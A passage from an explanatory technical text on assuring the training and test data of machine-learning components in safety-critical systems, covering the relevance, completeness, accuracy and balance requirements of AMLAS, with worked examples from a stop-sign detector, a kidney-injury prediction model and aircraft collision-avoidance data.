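An engineer who saw only the balanced results might not expect the car to brake for nothing twice as often as it brakes for a person. A test set that matches the frequencies in operation also has drawbacks. Out of 2,000 frames, only about 20 would contain a pedestrian, which is too few to estimate a miss rate of 2%. A detector that never reported anybody would also be right in 99% of frames.

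Reporting results separately for each class removes much of the difficulty that class imbalance causes in testing, because engineers can then calculate overall performance for any mix of classes. Imbalance is harder to handle in training. Developers can discard samples from common classes, add copies and variants of samples from rare classes, or give rare samples more weight, though Ashmore and colleagues warn that weighting can be ineffective for deep networks after many passes through the data.

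Discarding samples can damage completeness. In the stop-sign example, the team drops some of its surplus speed-limit signs, and one of those might be the only picture of a speed-limit sign in heavy rain. The team also merges several rare wildlife warnings into a single class. These changes balance the classes, but the model no longer learns to tell the wildlife warnings apart.

Completeness can also conflict with relevance. If heavy rain is rare in the collected pictures, a simulator can fill the gap, but the team then has to show that simulated rain is close enough to real rain. Foggy, dark and crowded scenes also improve completeness, but people probably label them least accurately. A cap on occlusion, like the 70% limit in Abbaspour and colleagues' requirement, reduces coverage somewhat in exchange for reliable labels.

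### What "representative" can mean

"Representative" is a risky word in a data requirement because its meaning changes with each heading. Under relevance, a representative sample is the right kind of sample, such as a picture from a camera in the right position. Under accuracy, Hawkins and colleagues use the related word "representation" for labels that correctly describe each sample. Under completeness, representative data include every kind of situation that matters. Under balance, each group has a suitable share of the data, which might be an equal share or the share it has in the world.

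*Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026), an interview study, found that by completeness practitioners mostly mean coverage of the situations in which a system must behave safely. One of them, who manages a product that analyses vehicle fleets, said that the most severe crashes destroy the vehicle's recording hardware, so the data contain no record of them. Collecting data from more driving would not fill this gap, and the data set could look excellent while missing the cases that matter most.

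The automotive specification ISO/PAS 8800 has a definition closer to matching frequencies, in which the distribution of the data corresponds to the environment. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, turn this into a number. They divide driving into categories, such as rainy, urban, night-time driving in heavy traffic, and compare each category's share of the data, π, with its share of real operation, θ. One of their measures is the total variation distance:

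D = ½ Σ |π − θ|

The sum runs over all categories. D is 0 when the two distributions match and 1 when they have no categories in common. The true shares in operation are unknown, so Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues estimate them from limited observations under a range of starting assumptions and report an interval for D.

The balanced test set in the invented pedestrian example has a distance of 0.49, which makes it look very unrepresentative, although it is the better set for finding missed pedestrians. If a data set matched operation except that it omitted a condition found in one frame in 10,000, its distance would be only 0.0001, even if that condition were a child running into the road. A low distance is good evidence that test results will reflect average performance, but very weak evidence that the data include the rare events that matter most in a safety case. A requirement should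 therefore specify the property needed and avoid the word "representative".

### Why these four kinds

The data argument pattern requires the team to justify its kinds of data requirement in J3.1. The history of the list offers only modest help with this justification, because Ashmore and colleagues found four key properties in the literature, which does not establish that there are no others. AMLAS requires engineers to consider all four, so the list is a minimum.

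*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts these four properties to systems that learn by trial and error, often in a simulator, with no fixed data set. Accuracy then means that the simulator reproduces real dynamics, and completeness means that it covers the operating environment. Balance requires the training plan to return the system to particular situations where appropriate.

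Rob Ashmore also helped to write a rival list in 2019, the nine areas of confidence that he and Banks derived from an aircraft software standard. They note that every check in the standard has a counterpart among the nine, which they take to suggest that the areas are necessary, and they do not claim that the list is complete. The nine areas can be matched to the four kinds roughly as follows:

| Area of confidence in the data | Nearest kind | What the kind leaves out |
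|---|---|---|
| Relates to the intent of the high-level requirements | Relevance | Tracing each data requirement to its source, a job for the justification report |
| Contains no bias | Balance | Systematic errors that counting does not reveal |
| Is sufficient | Completeness | The number of samples |
| Is correct in form and meaning | Accuracy | Little |
| Addresses normal and robustness behaviour | Completeness, over *O* and *F* | Little |
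| Is self-consistent | None | All of it, when the labels are true |
| Conforms to standards | None | All of it |
| Is compatible with the target computer | Relevance, in part | Limits of the hardware |
| Is verifiable | None | Whether anyone can check the data at all |

Self-consistency is the most serious omission. Suppose the landing drone's smooth touchdown in the wet gives the same readings as flight. Both recordings could come from the right aircraft and have true labels, in a data set that covers every condition in equal numbers. But no function can map the same readings to both "landing" and "in the air". The sufficiency claim, that a suitable model is possible, could therefore be false even if the data met sensible requirements of all four kinds. More data from the same sensors would not help. Banks and Ashmore's remedy is to redesign the system, for instance by adding a sensor.

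Recent lists add other properties, including quantity. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance call for an adequate number of samples as well as good labels and coverage. The examples Abbaspour and colleagues give include at least 10,000 fully annotated images for training and validation. The four definitions do not mention quantity. One picture for each combination, at most 1,728 in total, would satisfy the stop-sign detector's completeness requirement but would probably be far too few to train a good detector. The team can fix this without adding a fifth kind of requirement by setting a minimum number of pictures for every class and combination. This also works better than setting only a total, since 10,000 images could all show the same street.

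Relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance do not cover independence between data sets. If a team copied its development data and used the copy for verification, both sets would have all four properties to the same degree, but the test would be nearly worthless. Milder forms of overlap occur in practice. Abbaspour and colleagues describe research on nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two public driving data sets whose training and test portions often revisit the same places. When researchers separated the portions geographically, the performance of mapping models dropped significantly. AMLAS handles independence outside the data argument, where it calls for hiding the verification data from developers and keeping a log of the precautions. But hidden verification data can still be too similar to the development data, for example if both teams filmed the same street on the same afternoon.

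Ashmore and colleagues discuss leakage under relevance. They use the term for training data that contains information the system will not have in use. Their example is a patient identifier that takes distinctive values for people already diagnosed, so that a model could learn to infer the diagnosis from the identifier.

Many researchers are concerned with provenance, the record of where data came from and what people did to them. *From Data Quality to Data Trustworthiness in AI-Driven Software-Intensive Embedded Systems* (2026) reviewed 27 studies and identified 16 recurring concerns about data. Those about the source and handling of data, including provenance, appeared in 16 of the 27 studies. The four kinds of requirement do not fully cover provenance either. Two identical copies of a data set, one with a full history and one with none, are equally relevant and accurate, but a reviewer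 has better grounds for believing claims about the documented copy. In AMLAS, teams record this history in the data generation log, so they don't need to add a fifth kind of requirement for it.

Timeliness is mostly part of relevance. Pictures of a junction that has since been rebuilt are irrelevant because they no longer match the operating domain. *Data Requirement Goal Modeling for Machine Learning Systems* (2025) lists freshness separately, beside consistency, completeness and balance. A separate heading is still useful as a reminder to repeat the relevance check, because a result from 2024 is poor evidence about the roads of 2026. The paper also places accuracy under completeness, on the grounds that wrong values can leave data incomplete, so the boundaries between headings are partly a matter of choice.

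Relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance are easier to remember than the nine properties in ISO/PAS 8800, and each prompts a different check. The longer list is not necessarily safer, because it separates accuracy, correctness and integrity, which are easy to confuse. The main disadvantage of the four headings is that their definitions are much broader than their names. Ashmore and colleagues' discussion of relevance includes malicious entries that plant a hidden backdoor in a model, and their discussion of accuracy includes protection against unauthorised changes. An engineer who had read only the headings would probably not look for either topic there. In J3.1, a team could present the four as a minimum and say where the safety case deals with independence and provenance. Where different situations can produce the same sensor readings, the team should add self-consistency as a fifth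 heading.

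## Why the data requirements themselves must be justified

Checking data against a list of requirements cannot reveal what the list leaves out, so the claim that the list is sufficient needs its own evidence. Hawkins and colleagues give little detail about this evidence. They ask for an analysis of whether the data to be collected will preserve the intent of the ML safety requirements, and say the analysis may involve expert review and statistical techniques.

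A practical way to test a list of requirements is to look for a bad data set that would pass.

### Five requirements for a stop-sign detector

Paterson and colleagues label the stop-sign detector's three component requirements SR1 (detection within 80 metres), SR2 (few false detections) and SR3 (accurate position). MLR1 is the required mean average precision of 0.90, and MLR2 extends it to varying rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage. There are five data requirements:

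- **DR1:** The images are sufficiently representative of those from the vehicle's own camera.
- **DR2:** Every road sign in the images is one found on UK roads.
- **DR3:** Each bounding box contains the whole stop sign, including any hidden part.
- **DR4:** There are equal numbers of samples of each road sign in the Highway Code.
- **DR5:** The samples represent each viable combination of the six features in MLR2.

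Paterson and colleagues explain how the data meet each requirement, but they give few reasons for choosing these five.

DR1 exists because a detector trained on one camera's pictures may do badly on another's. The data came from a different camera, which the team accepted because its performance was comparable and its resolution identical. But resolution alone does not determine how clearly a distant sign appears. Suppose both cameras produce images 1,920 pixels wide, but the camera used for the data has a 60-degree field of view and the car's has a 100-degree field. A stop sign 75 centimetres wide and 80 metres away would be about 16 pixels wide in the training images and about 8 in the car's. Since SR1 requires detection at that distance, DR1 would serve safety better if it specified how large a sign 80 metres away must appear in the images.

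DR2 excludes signs that the car will never encounter. Even with those signs removed, the team's German images show roads where traffic and most signs are on the right. A detector trained on them might learn to expect stop signs on the wrong side of a British road. DR2 does not prevent this, because it concerns only the signs. It also does little to help meet SR2. Paterson and colleagues mention that a detector might mistake trees and advertising boards for stop signs, but none of the five requirements calls for pictures of them.

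DR3 sets a minimum size for each box but no maximum, so a box around the entire image would comply. If the car estimated distance from the size of the box, labels twice as wide as they should be could make a sign 60 metres away seem 30 metres away. The score in MLR1 would not reveal this error if the test labels had the same fault, because mean average precision compares the model's boxes with the labels, not with the signs.

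DR4 is the hardest to connect with safety. SR1 to SR3 all concern stop signs, but DR4 requires as many pictures of a deer warning sign as of a stop sign. Mistakes also differ in seriousness. Hawkins and colleagues point out that reading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph matters less than reading it as 70 mph. Paterson and colleagues advise having enough samples of each class to satisfy the ML safety requirements. For this detector, that could mean many more pictures of stop signs than of wildlife signs, plus extra pictures of signs easily confused with stop signs.

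The team merged rare wildlife warnings to make the classes equal in size, but DR4 requires equal numbers of each sign, and those still differ. If the car never needs to distinguish deer from ducks, the merger is harmless and DR4 was stricter than safety required; otherwise, the merger removed information the detector needed. The validation results would look the same in both cases, so a reviewer cannot judge the merger without knowing the reason for DR4.

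DR5 has the clearest justification, since it follows directly from MLR2, but it is only as good as the choice of six features. Distance is not among them, so the data could meet DR5 even if every stop sign were within 20 metres of the camera. Snow is also missing, although a similar example in the 2021 AMLAS guidance, a classifier for 43 types of road sign, includes light and heavy snow. The AMLAS example also covers signs up to 70% hidden, whereas the 2025 list stops at 50%, but it leaves out glare and damage. Both lists are only illustrations, but they differ a lot for such similar tasks. Paterson and colleagues accept that the safety argument will need to justify the chosen features.

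DR5 also does not specify which sign should appear in each combination of conditions, so a data set might pass if it showed wildlife warnings in fog but stop signs only in clear weather.

### Sex balance in a kidney-injury model

The stop-sign data are imaginary, so nobody can measure the effect of these gaps. There is real evidence from DeepMind's kidney model, whose training data were 93.6% male. DeepMind developed the model with the records of 703,782 US veterans and reported in 2019 that it could predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead.

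*Generalizability of an acute kidney injury prediction model across health systems* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested whether more balanced data would help, and *Development and Validation of Transportable, Clinically Applicable and Scalable Machine Learning Models* (Cao, 2024) gives the detailed results. DeepMind's model was not public, so the researchers built an approximation of it. They used decision trees, which DeepMind had also tried, because their computers could not efficiently train a neural network like DeepMind's main model. They trained it on data from hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), where 94% of patients were men. They tested it on other VA patients and on patients at the University of Michigan, about half of whom were women.

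They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen case that leads to kidney injury than to one that does not. Guessing gives 50%. For kidney injury of any severity, the model did almost equally well for both sexes at Michigan and slightly worse for women at the VA. The gap between the sexes was much larger for severe injury, which usually means that creatinine, a waste product in the blood, has more than tripled or that the patient needs dialysis.

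The researchers next continued the training with Michigan data, adding 10 trees to the original 160. The results for severe injury were:

| Patients tested | Model | AUC, women | AUC, men | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VA | Original | 71.1% | 83.9% | 13 |
| VA | Updated | 69.1% | 82.8% | 14 |
| Michigan | Original | 76.3% | 82.7% | 6 |
| Michigan | Updated | 85.5% | 88.6% | 3 |

The update therefore halved the gap at Michigan but did not close it at the VA. Cao says the gap at the VA worsened, but the evidence of a change is weak. Only 94 women in the whole VA group developed severe injury, and the 95% confidence interval for the updated model's AUC on VA women runs from 63% to 75%. The uncertainty is probably greater than that, because the calculation treats each six-hourly prediction as independent even though many concern the same patient.

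The improvement at Michigan is also hard to attribute to sex balance alone. The added records came from a different hospital as well as a more balanced group of patients, and the AUC for men rose by about 6 points, so some of the gain for women probably came from adapting the model to Michigan.

To find out why the gap persisted at the VA, the researchers sampled Michigan women who resembled the VA women in average age, race, and rates of chronic kidney disease and heart failure. The updated model had an AUC of 85.6% for these women, compared with 69.1% for women at the VA. Cao concludes that differences in medical practice are a more likely explanation than differences between patients. The University of Michigan's *An AI model predicting acute kidney injury works* suggests that the explanation lies in differences in how the VA treats men and women. This reasoning depends on ruling out differences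 between patients, but the two groups could still differ in ways that the researchers did not match.

Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model for acute kidney injury*, tested a different model across six US health systems. They found that performance was likely to fall when a model moved between systems, because risk factors varied among their populations.

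A requirement for sex balance would therefore have been reasonable, but there is no good evidence that it would have been enough. The VA training set contained 10,083 women, but only about 60 of them would have developed severe injury if such cases were spread evenly across the data. A team could balance the data perfectly by discarding most of the men and still have only those 60 or so women with severe injury to learn from. A better requirement might set a minimum number of women with severe injury and specify the range of hospitals they should come from.

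### Whether testing makes the justification unnecessary

Testing a model on verification data may not reveal a missing data requirement, because the verification data and the data requirements often come from the same analysis of what could go wrong. Verification data from a separate analysis would be a good check. Hawkins and colleagues want engineers to judge the completeness of both the training data and the testing by the dimensions of variation in the ML safety requirements.

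In the stop-sign example, the verification team adds pictures at the extremes of the six listed features. It also asks experts for combinations that human drivers or earlier autonomous systems have found difficult, such as an obscured sign in fog and low light. But all three of these conditions are already on the original list. If neither the developers nor the verification team has any pictures of snow, hiding the verification pictures from the developers won't help find that gap.

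A formula from Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, makes it possible to work out how misleading such a test could be. Pai, an engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center, defines a model's probability of failure as

P(failure) = Σ 1(x) Pr(x)

The sum runs over all possible inputs. Pr(x) is the probability of meeting input x in operation, and 1(x) is 1 if the model gets that input wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The result therefore depends on how often each input occurs as well as on the model. Now divide the inputs into two groups. An omitted condition accounts for a share p of operation, and the model fails there at rate q. Everywhere else it fails at rate e. The formula becomes

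P(failure) = pq + (1 − p)e

Suppose the omitted condition makes up 1% of operation, and the model fails 30% of the time there and 0.1% of the time elsewhere. The true failure rate is 0.3% + 0.099%, or about 0.4%. A test without the omitted condition measures a rate of 0.1%, so the model fails four times as often as measured, and three-quarters of its failures occur in the untested condition.

More testing of the same kind would increase confidence in the wrong figure. With 10,000 test images, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.04% to 0.16%. With a million, it would narrow to between 0.094% and 0.106%, still well below the true rate of 0.4%.

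A random sample of real operation would expose this omission even if nobody had thought of the condition. Among 10,000 frames, about 100 would show the omitted condition, and the model would fail on about 30 of those and about 10 of the rest. Such data are the best support for the engineer's objection. But random sampling works poorly for rare conditions. If a condition occurs in one frame in 100,000, a sample of 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of including it. Real recordings are also rarely random. A month of filming in July would include no snow, however many frames it produced.

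How much the two data sets have in common also depends on who chooses them. Verification engineers whose job is to find realistic failures might think of snow even if it isn't on the list. In medicine, developers can test a model at a hospital that had no part in its design, as the Michigan researchers did. But *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction* notes that systematic reviews have repeatedly found too little such testing. Testing can replace some of the justification, but only to the extent that the test data come from different people and sources.

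### Evidence for a claim of possibility

Hawkins and colleagues want requirements that are "sufficient to ensure it is possible" to develop a suitable model. There are two ways to read this:

- **Weak reading:** At least one data set that meets the requirements would allow developers to build a suitable model.
- **Strong reading:** Every data set that meets the requirements would allow developers to build a suitable model.

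The weak reading is almost useless. A list that required only colour images would satisfy it, because some excellent data sets are in colour. A safety case needs something closer to the strong reading, because the team could end up with any data set that meets the requirements.

One counterexample is enough to refute the strong reading. A data set in which every stop sign is within 20 metres of the camera meets DR5, but nobody could reasonably expect it to produce a detector that works at 80 metres. If several capable people try and fail to construct such counterexamples, that is some evidence for the sufficiency claim. However, almost no list of requirements would satisfy the strong reading, because someone could always contrive an absurd data set that meets the list, such as one filmed entirely on a single street. It seems reasonable to limit the claim to data sets that the team might realistically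 produce with its planned collection methods.

Positive evidence can come from precedent, human performance or a pilot study. In the stop-sign example, the developers choose YOLO, a widely used object detector, because it has worked in similar settings, and they consider starting from a network already trained for an autonomous truck. The report would have to argue that the two tasks are similar enough for the precedent to apply. If people can reliably find a stop sign 8 pixels wide in the car's images, the images contain the necessary information, though this does not prove that a network can learn to use it. If people cannot find the sign, the team should check whether the camera is good enough before buying more pictures. The most direct evidence comes from a pilot study, in which the team trains a trial model on a small sample of the proposed kind of data.

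Once the final model has passed verification, the team may want to cite it as proof that its requirements were sufficient. This can easily become circular:

1. The data requirements are sufficient because developers used them to build a model that satisfies the ML safety requirements.
2. The model satisfies the ML safety requirements because it passed its tests on the verification data.
3. The verification data are good enough because they meet the data requirements.
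4. Meeting the data requirements is good enough because the requirements are sufficient.

The last step assumes the claim that the first step was meant to prove. If the requirements omit snow, every step can look convincing even though the detector fails in snow.

To avoid the circularity, the team has to support step 3 by other means, such as a random sample from road trials or test cases that a separate group drew from accident records. The model's success is then real evidence, but for a narrower claim than the strong reading, because it concerns only the data set the team used. That may be enough for the current model's safety case. If the company later retrains the detector on new pictures that meet the same requirements, however, the earlier success will be much weaker evidence, since the new pictures may lack something useful that the old ones contained by luck.

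### What goes into a justification report

A justification report should first trace the requirements in both directions. The team asks which ML safety requirement each data requirement serves. For the stop-sign detector, this would have raised doubts about DR4, because neither MLR1 nor MLR2 calls for equal numbers of every sign. The team also asks which data requirements serve each safety need, which would have shown that nothing on the list provides the look-alike objects needed for SR2. The developers of SMIRK, an emergency braking system for pedestrians, recorded such links in a traceability matrix and had people inspect their requirements.

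Tracing data requirements to the ML safety requirements cannot reveal a dimension of variation that is missing from both. DR5 traces to MLR2, for example, but neither mentions snow or distance. To find such omissions, the team has to go back to the hazard. A car might enter a junction at speed because the detector missed a stop sign. The detector might have missed it because a branch or snow covered the sign, somebody had twisted it round, low sun dazzled the camera, or the sign was too far away to show clearly. Each cause should become a dimension of variation, unless the team records a reason for leaving it out. Hawkins and colleagues suggest looking for dimensions in differences within the domain itself, such as ethnicity among patients; in external factors, such as weather and sensor limits; and in the known ways the technology fails.

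The limits of each dimension need reasons too. If the list stops at signs that are 50% hidden, the report should explain what the car does when a sign is 60% hidden. The explanation depends on the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which the system is meant to operate. Any list of dimensions is provisional because, as Paterson and colleagues note, engineers need a complete description of the ODD to derive appropriate behaviour, and how to assure that completeness is still a research topic.

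Expert inspection can find gaps in the list, but reviewers who start from a finished list may check only what is on it. It helps if each expert writes a separate list before seeing the team's. The overlap between the experts' lists then gives a rough estimate of how many dimensions they all missed. Suppose one expert lists 12 dimensions and another lists 10, with 8 in common. If they worked independently, the estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 8 = 15. Together they found 14, which suggests that one is still missing. Experts with the same training tend to overlook the same things, so the real total is probably higher.

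The team should also decide which sources to keep for verification. Accident records and the failures of earlier systems are useful when writing data requirements, but if the team uses all of them for that purpose, the verification engineers will have no independent sources left.

Statistical and pilot studies can show which dimensions matter and how many samples the model needs. To find out whether snow matters, the team could train one trial model with snowy pictures and one without, and compare them on snowy roads. To set a minimum number of pictures, it could train on increasing amounts of data and see how fast the errors fall. An entry in a justification report might combine these kinds of evidence as follows, with invented figures:

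| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Data requirement | The development data include at least 10,000 pictures of stop signs between 60 and 80 metres away. |
| Safety requirement served | SR1, detection within 80 metres in 95% of frames |
| Hazard | The car notices a stop sign too late and enters the junction at speed. |
| Pilot study | With 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 such pictures, trial models missed 12%, 9% and 6.8% of distant signs. Each doubling removed a quarter of the misses, so 10,000 pictures should bring the rate down to about 4.6%. |
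| Inspection | A reviewer pointed out that all the pictures could show the same few signs, so the team added a minimum number of locations. |
| Assumptions | Signs are at least 75 centimetres wide, and errors continue to fall at the same rate. |
| Remaining doubt | The pilot included little fog, so the estimate may be too low for foggy days. |

The extrapolation is the weakest part of this entry, because improvement from extra data may slow down. The team should repeat the calculation as the pictures arrive and change the requirement if necessary. Later tests may also reveal a missing requirement. Hawkins and colleagues describe a model that does worse than expected in internal testing. An error analysis shows that many of its mistakes involve bright sunlight. The developers might then collect more sunny pictures, but they should also revise the data requirements and the report so that the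 next data set does not have the same gap.

Under AMLAS, data requirements must state their assumptions about the operating environment, and some assumptions can justify an omission. Leaving out snow is reasonable if the car will not drive itself in snow, but the safety case must then show that the car can recognise snow and hand over control or stop safely. Other assumptions can stop being true. Hawkins and colleagues mention models that predict deaths among patients admitted to intensive care with COVID-19, which are highly sensitive to each hospital's admission criteria. Those criteria change with demand and capacity, so data that were suitable when beds were plentiful might be unsuitable a month later. The report should therefore state which assumptions somebody needs to keep checking.

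### From system safety to model performance

Any mistake in MLR1 carries over to the data requirements that trace to it. If 0.90 is the wrong threshold, data sufficient to reach it may still be inadequate for building a safe detector. Pai works on the earlier link between the safety of a whole aircraft and the performance required of a model inside it.

Aviation regulators limit how often a failure may occur, depending on its severity. A minor failure, such as one that slightly increases the crew's workload, may occur up to once in 1,000 flight hours on average. Engineers have divided these limits among hardware components but not software. For software, they rely on a rigorous development process. Pai expects that engineers will also have to assign numerical limits to ML components, and finds that current aviation guidance does not explain how to turn a limit into valid performance requirements.

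Pai's example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a no-entry sign. A neural network looks for the sign in camera images, and the system confirms a detection if the network finds the sign in enough of 12 successive images. An earlier safety analysis set the acceptable probability of missing a sign at 4 in 10,000 per flight. Pai halves this to 2 in 10,000, mainly because an average flight encounters two signs. The method then derives the number of detections needed for confirmation and the acceptable probability of missing the sign in a single image.

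The result depends heavily on whether misses in successive images are related. Suppose the system must detect the sign in at least 6 of 12 images. If misses were independent, the network could miss the sign in about 12% of images and still stay within the limit of 2 in 10,000. But if snow covers the sign, the network will probably miss it in all 12 images, and checking more images will not help. A condition that always hides the sign would reach the limit by itself if it affected one sign in 5,000.

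A team can use this to decide which conditions its data requirements can safely ignore. If a condition is likely to make the model fail in every image and affects close to one sign in 5,000 or more, it needs either its own data requirement or protection from another part of the system. Pai's method concerns the model's performance, not its training data, so this use extends the method. The team also needs to know how often snow covers signs, and if nobody has measured that, it would have to list its estimate among the assumptions in the justification report.

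## Showing that the data meet the requirements

Once a team has justified its data requirements, it has to show that the data sets meet them. It supports this satisfaction claim with the data generation log and the data validation results.

### The data generation log

The log covers collection, preprocessing and augmentation. Collection means obtaining samples by making new recordings or reusing existing data. Preprocessing puts the samples into a form a model can learn from, for example by adding labels or filling in missing measurements. Augmentation adds samples that were impractical to gather, by altering existing ones or using a stand-in for the real world, such as a simulator.

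Hawkins and colleagues give several examples of decisions that belong in the log. Each reason leaves a reviewer with something to ask:

| Activity | Decision | Reason | What a reviewer might ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Film from an experimental variant of the planned car | Differences in how the two cars move should not affect video used to judge the distance to the car in front | Is the camera in the same place on both cars? |
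| Preprocessing | Estimate missing blood pressures from patients' ages | The recorded data show a correlation between the two | Do patients without a reading differ from the rest? |
| Augmentation | Simulate many lighting conditions from one picture of an object | The simulated light reflects real light well enough | Has anyone compared the results with real pictures? |
| Augmentation | Rotate each chest X-ray by up to 15 degrees, in steps of one degree | The classifier must tolerate such rotations | Do copies of one X-ray appear in more than one data set? |

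The camera question matters because a proxy vehicle can differ from the planned one in ways the team did not mention. *Towards Safer Cities* (2026), a method for planning urban driving data sets, warns that perception algorithms trained on passenger-car data may transfer less well to other viewpoints. An entry that discusses only the car's movement would not show whether a difference in viewpoint matters.

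The blood pressure entry has a subtler problem, because linear regression on age gives every patient of the same age the same estimate. Hawkins and colleagues note that clinical data sets often lack 30% to 80% of their values, so a team may have to estimate many readings. If the correlation between age and blood pressure were 0.4, the estimates would have only 16% (0.4 squared) of the variance of real readings. A 50-year-old with dangerously high blood pressure whose reading was missing would appear with the average for that age. Such patients are among the most important for a model that predicts heart disease, so the log should identify which values are estimates.

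The order of the steps matters for the X-rays. Rotating each image up to 15 degrees in both directions turns 1,000 X-rays into 31,000 pictures of the same 1,000 chests. If the team shuffled the pictures before dividing them into data sets, nearly every patient would appear in both the development data and the test data. A reviewer can easily spot this mistake if the order is in the log, but may struggle to find it from the pictures alone.

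When data is simulated, Hawkins and colleagues want the team to record the simulator's configuration so that others can reproduce the data. They also say the simulator might need a separate approval process, as software tools sometimes do in aerospace.

One team might film British roads all winter, while another buys German pictures and adds simulated rain. Both data sets could meet the same requirements, and a reviewer needs the logs of how each was made to know which weaknesses to look for. But a log is only context for the claim that the data meet the requirements, since it can accurately describe how a team collected unsuitable data. A record that every labeller was trained is a reason to expect good labels, but somebody still has to check them.

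### Checking relevance

A team can check some relevance requirements sample by sample. For example, it can check that each road sign is one found in Britain. Other requirements need an argument about the differences between the data and the environment where the system will work. If a team uses American hospital data for a British prognosis system, Hawkins and colleagues expect it to state how demographics, policies and equipment differ between the two countries, and how those differences affect the data's validity. If non-medical staff collect medical images away from a hospital, the team has to argue that neither the setting nor the staff's inexperience affected the images.

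A team that uses a simulator has to identify where the simulation differs from reality and show that the differences do not matter for safety. Simulated pictures that look realistic to people may still differ from real ones in details that a network relies on. The team can check more directly by running the same detector on real and simulated pictures of the same conditions. If it misses 15% of stop signs in 200 real foggy pictures but only 5% in 200 simulated ones, the simulated fog is probably too easy, and tests that use it will make the detector look better than it is. Similar miss rates would be encouraging, though the team should also check that the detector misses the same kinds of sign in both.

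This check needs some real foggy pictures, so a simulator can add to a small real sample but is hard to justify as a complete replacement for one.

### Checking completeness

Rainfall and the hidden share of a sign vary continuously, so the number of possible conditions is infinite. Hawkins and colleagues suggest dividing each continuous feature into levels, and they want the team to justify the levels. Their example is a classifier for 43 types of road sign, with seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of occlusion from 0 to 70%. This gives a grid of

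43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 cells

A program can count the pictures in each cell and list the empty cells. It might find that no picture shows a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning.

Filling the grid takes many more than 16,856 pictures. Even if every picture were equally likely to fall in any cell, the expected number of empty cells after *N* pictures would be about 16,856 × e^(−*N*/16,856). After 50,000 pictures, about 870 cells would still be empty. The team would need about 164,000 pictures to expect fewer than one empty cell. Real pictures cluster in common conditions, so the team would really need many more. Adding one more feature with four levels would also multiply the number of cells by four. Hawkins and colleagues accept that most practical systems cannot achieve completeness. *SCOUT* (2025), a paper on coverage in autonomous driving, treats exposure to every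 unsafe event as impractical.

Pairwise coverage is a less demanding standard that comes from software testing. It requires every level of one feature to appear at least once with every level of each other feature. The road-sign grid has six pairs of features, which give

43×7 + 43×7 + 43×8 + 7×7 + 7×8 + 7×8 = 1,107 pairs of levels

Each picture covers six of these pairs. The team needs at least 344 pictures, one for each of the 43 × 8 combinations of sign and occlusion. With a careful choice of time and weather, the same pictures can cover all the other pairs. These 344 pictures are about 2% of the full grid.

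Covering only pairs of conditions takes fewer pictures because combinations of three or more can be left out. Time, weather and occlusion have 392 combinations, so 344 pictures must miss at least 48 of them. One of these might be a sign that is 70% hidden, in heavy fog, at night. The data could still cover every pair of these conditions by including a fully visible sign in heavy fog at night, a 70% hidden sign on a clear night, and a 70% hidden sign in heavy fog at noon. But it would not reveal a failure that occurs only when all three conditions coincide.

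Pairwise coverage also depends on the list of features and levels. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, measured it for a network that marks railway tracks in pictures taken from trains and trams. The data covered 712 of 714 pairs of labels, or 99.7%, but the weather labels included only sunny, rainy and cloudy, not fog. When Sahu and Carlan added synthetic fog to the test pictures, the network's score for overlap between the marked and correct areas fell from 57.7% to 43.9%. In a similar experiment with snow, the share of stop signs that a different network missed rose from 3.3% to 32.6%.

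The way the software drew the fog and snow may have caused part of these drops, so the exact figures are unreliable estimates of real performance. They are still good evidence that a coverage score can be nearly perfect while an important condition remains untested. Sahu and Carlan also point out that a single picture can fill a cell, however critical the condition.

A second kind of coverage can sometimes reveal a missing category. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two measures that de Gelder and colleagues proposed for driving data. One is the share of the ODD that the recordings cover, and the other is the share of the recordings that the list of categories covers. If 2% of a team's pictures fit none of its weather categories, the team should look at those pictures and may find that they show fog. The second measure can reveal the missing fog category only if the team filmed in fog.

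### Checking balance

Counting the samples in each class is easy, but Hawkins and colleagues also want statements about the balance of features, such as the number of samples at each level of occlusion. Sample counts can overstate how varied the data are. A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces 90 pictures of a sign in three seconds. These add 90 to the count for that class, but they all show one sign in one place and one kind of weather. The number of separate signs or locations is a better guide to how much variety the model has to learn from.

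If a requirement specifies a distribution other than equal numbers, the team needs a way to measure how far the data depart from it. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues tried several such measures at the German Aerospace Center, in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026). Their data came from simulated encounters between aircraft, in which one experimental system advised climbing or descending and another advised turning. For each system they had 1.97 million rows of inputs, such as the difference in altitude between the two aircraft.

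They divided most inputs into 100 bins and compared the share of data in each bin with a target share. One of their measures was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ P log(P/Q)

P is the target share for a bin, Q is the actual share, and the sum runs over all bins. D is 0 when the distributions match and large when bins hold much less data than they should. Stefani and colleagues treated a D of 0.5 or more as a failure. The altitude difference scored 1.04, although nearly 90% of its bins contained data. Most of the data lay within 500 feet of zero, while the target spread across 2,800 feet in each direction. The angle between the aircraft's headings scored 1.16, although 95% of its bins contained data.

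The chi-squared test, a standard check that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) mentions for this purpose, was useless here. It tests whether the data differ from the target at all, and with enough data it detects differences too small to matter. Suppose a bin should hold 1% of the rows and holds 1.05%. With 1,970 rows, this adds about 0.05 to the test statistic, but with 1.97 million it adds about 49. The test rejected even the distribution of time remaining until closest approach, which was almost perfectly uniform, as intended, with a divergence of 0.0002. The test also assumes independent samples, but many of the rows came from successive moments of the same encounter.

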